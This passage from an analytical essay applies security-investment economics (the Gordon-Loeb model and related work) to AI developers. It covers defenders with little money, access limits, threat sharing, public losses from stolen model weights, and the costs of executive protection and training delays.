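At first, most of the flaws an attacker finds are new to the defender, but later the defender has already fixed nearly all the flaws there are to find. This gives a developer with money and skilled staff a reason to keep going through the middle period, when more work seems to make matters worse.

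The result depends on the supply of flaws being limited. Murphy and Stone point out that real systems keep changing and that even repairs can create new flaws. The result also doesn't apply to every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied widely between military examples, and that missiles are likely to favour the attacker however much both sides invest.

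Comparing attackers' and defenders' budgets doesn't settle who has the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that some people think heavy defensive spending shows attackers are ahead, but that estimates of what attacks cost vary widely. The term "offence-defence balance" can refer to spending, but also to the amount of damage or how difficult each side's work is.

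### Defenders with little money

Assuming equal investment is generous to defenders. If the attacker in the example finds 90% of the flaws and the defender still finds only 10%, the attacker has 81 usable flaws. Murphy and Stone argue that many companies are in roughly this position. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor login, and 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year.

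These companies may have been making a reasonable bet. Skilled criminals were scarce, and most had better targets. In the Gordon-Loeb model, a small chance of being attacked lowers the expected loss. Suppose a small firm would lose $2 million in a successful attack, has a 50% chance of stopping one, and can halve its risk for $100,000. The firm does best to spend nothing extra if the chance of an attack this year is 10%, but to spend the $100,000 if the chance is 40%.

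Cheap AI agents increase the number of attacks each firm can expect, because an attacker no longer has to choose between targets. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to learn this late, since companies tend to increase spending sharply only after an attack. Some may never catch up. In the simulations in *CyGym* (2025), defenders tended not to defend when it cost too much, and in extreme cases stopped entirely.

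A large developer can't ignore this, because its suppliers include such firms. Giving a small contractor free security tools will often be cheaper than defending against an intruder who gets in through the contractor's account.

### Does better offence force higher spending?

Defenders don't have to spend more when attackers improve. They can always accept more risk, but they can also limit it without raising their budgets to match. The table uses the first function again, with v doubling from 20% to 40%. Before the doubling, the example developer spent $35 million, had a 4.5% breach probability and had an expected loss of $45 million a year.

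| Response | Spending | Breach probability | Average loss from breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend what is cheapest overall | $53 million | 6.3% | $63 million |
| Keep the old level of risk | $79 million | 4.5% | $45 million |
| Hold half as much that is worth stealing | $35 million | 8.9% | $45 million |
| Narrow access until v is 20% again | $35 million | 4.5% | $45 million |
| Use defences that achieve twice as much per dollar | $40 million | 4.5% | $45 million |

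The last three rows leave out the costs of making the change, which may be considerable.

**Holding less** works well for customer data, old models and forgotten copies. It keeps the average loss down but doesn't stop break-ins from becoming more common, so a company that chooses it needs a good response plan. It works badly for the newest model because the developer needs the whole weights file, though the company can decide not to give the model a dangerous ability, or wait to add it until its defences are ready.

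Narrower access is more inconvenient than expensive. In Choi's model, a company gives more capable AI agents wider access. For each unit of AI it uses, the company should buy √(λθ) − 1 units of defence, where θ is the AI's capability and λ measures how much damage a break-in does. If λθ is 1 or less, it should buy none. With a λ of 4, upgrading the AI from a capability of 1 to 4 raises the defence needed per unit of AI from 1 unit to 3.

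In that setting, a better model can lead the company to use less AI. If other productivity gains in Choi's model have a value of 4, the best amount of AI falls from 2 units to 1 after the upgrade. If the company contains the damage by splitting up its data and limiting each agent's rights until λ is 1, the best amount instead rises to 5 units, each needing only 1 unit of defence. The model is deliberately simple and its units are abstract, but it gives managers a reason to pay for access limits from the AI budget as well as the security budget. Choi also warns that these changes are slow and get harder as they proceed, so they can't counter a sudden jump in attackers' skill.

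**Shared threat information** from an attack on one company helps protect others. Bono measures the attacker's advantage as the effect of one more unit of attacking AI divided by the effect of one more unit of defensive AI. Suppose this ratio is 0.5 for a company with one system to defend. If the company has ten systems and the same security team must divide its attention among them, the ratio rises to 5. The ratio falls to 0.91 if what the team learns on one system is half as useful on each of the others, and returns to 0.5 if it is fully useful on them.

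A company can do much of this internally by collecting its alerts in one place. Bono argues from general economics, not from his model, that companies will share too little with each other because each contributor gets only part of the benefit. This probably explains the three days that OpenAI and Hugging Face might have saved by sharing information. Sharing can't stop a break-in through a trusted supplier's software, but it can help detect what the intruder does next.

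**Cheaper defence** has the best figures in the table for a company that can't reduce its exposure. If attackers and defensive tools both become twice as effective, the risk stays the same and the budget rises by only $5 million. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to a sudden advance in defensive technology and finds that such an advance could significantly reduce spending. Murphy and Stone describe a real example, in which Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program, and repaired it before release.

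Attackers can often use the same tools, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defensive AI may also speed up offence and shift the balance unpredictably. Bono adds that an attacker can use a flaw immediately, while a defender has to develop a fix that doesn't break anything else. A developer that buys an AI tool for finding flaws should therefore also pay for engineers to fix them.

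When attackers improve, a defender must respond or accept more risk. It has to spend more only if it wants the same protection for the same assets while access stays the same and its tools don't improve. A company that serves a leading model to the public is close to this position with the model's weights, because it can't reduce what it holds and has already restricted access, but it has more options for most of its other assets.

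### Losses that fall on the public

So far, L has included only the company's own loss. If thieves used a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the security budget. Murphy and Stone note that companies are rarely liable for what a breach costs their customers or society, so they may leave those costs out of their calculations.

Suppose the theft of the example developer's weights would cost the public $9 billion in addition to the company's $1 billion, and v is 40%.

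| Whose losses count | Best budget | Breach probability | Average total loss, public and private |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | $53 million | 6.3% | $632 million |
| Everyone's | $190 million | 2.0% | $200 million |

The extra $137 million would prevent $432 million of harm on average, but the company has no financial reason to spend it because nearly all the benefit goes to others. The calculation probably understates the gap, because Gordon and Loeb did not design their model for catastrophes, where people reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid the worst case.

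Small penalties barely change how much the company should spend on security. If every theft led to a $1 million fine, the maximum per violation of California's SB 53, the company's best budget would rise by about $32,000. Making the company pay for the harm would close the gap in principle, but a developer can't pay $9 billion it doesn't have. For very large losses, requiring a level of security is therefore more dependable than making the company pay afterwards, provided someone outside the company checks that it meets the requirement.

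Companies can also spend too much on the wrong things. Bono points out that some private security only sends the attacker to a neighbour. Each company then pays to be a less attractive target than the next, and the total number of attacks hardly changes. A higher fence may have this effect, but keeping a dangerous model's weights from criminals protects people far beyond the company, so the case for public rules is strongest there.

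### What companies have paid

Security budgets are mostly secret, but American companies have to disclose some of what they spend on protecting executives. According to an analysis by the executive-pay research firm Equilar, cited by The Wall Street Journal, 38.1% of technology companies in the S&P 500 reported such spending in 2025, up from 26.8% in 2021. Palantir's spending rose 150% in a year to nearly $3 million. Oracle's rose from $3 million to $5.6 million, most of it for Larry Ellison's home, and Salesforce's rose by about $1 million to about $4 million.

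Anthropic's protection has also grown, although the Journal gives no cost. The company has had round-the-clock security since 2024. One of its security employees wrote that his job in 2025 was to protect the chief executive, but soon expanded to the founders, other senior executives and their families around the world.

These figures are consistent with threats raising costs, but they are weak evidence about AI, because the 2025 spending came before the attacks of spring 2026 and a famous billionaire needs guards for many reasons. The amounts are also small compared with the budgets in the worked example. Oracle's $5.6 million is about a tenth of the $53 million that the example developer should spend on protecting its weights at a v of 40%. A company can therefore usually afford to protect its people properly without taking money from its computer security, and it shouldn't use the Gordon-Loeb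 formula to value their lives.

The largest cost of security may fall outside the security budget, in delays to new models. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a training delay of at least six weeks. If the example developer delayed a new model that would earn it $460 million a year in profit by six weeks, it would lose $53 million, as much as its whole cheapest security budget at a v of 40%. It would also give up between a fifth and a third of its lead over open-weight rivals that are four to seven months behind.

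Anthropic chose the delay, and only partly for security, so it doesn't show that attackers forced the company to wait. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the delay's cost was due to security. Waiting can replace some spending, since a security team that can't hire fast enough may be able to finish the same work with more time. The example developer should therefore decide which controls must work before training begins, and start on them early enough that a missing one doesn't delay the model.
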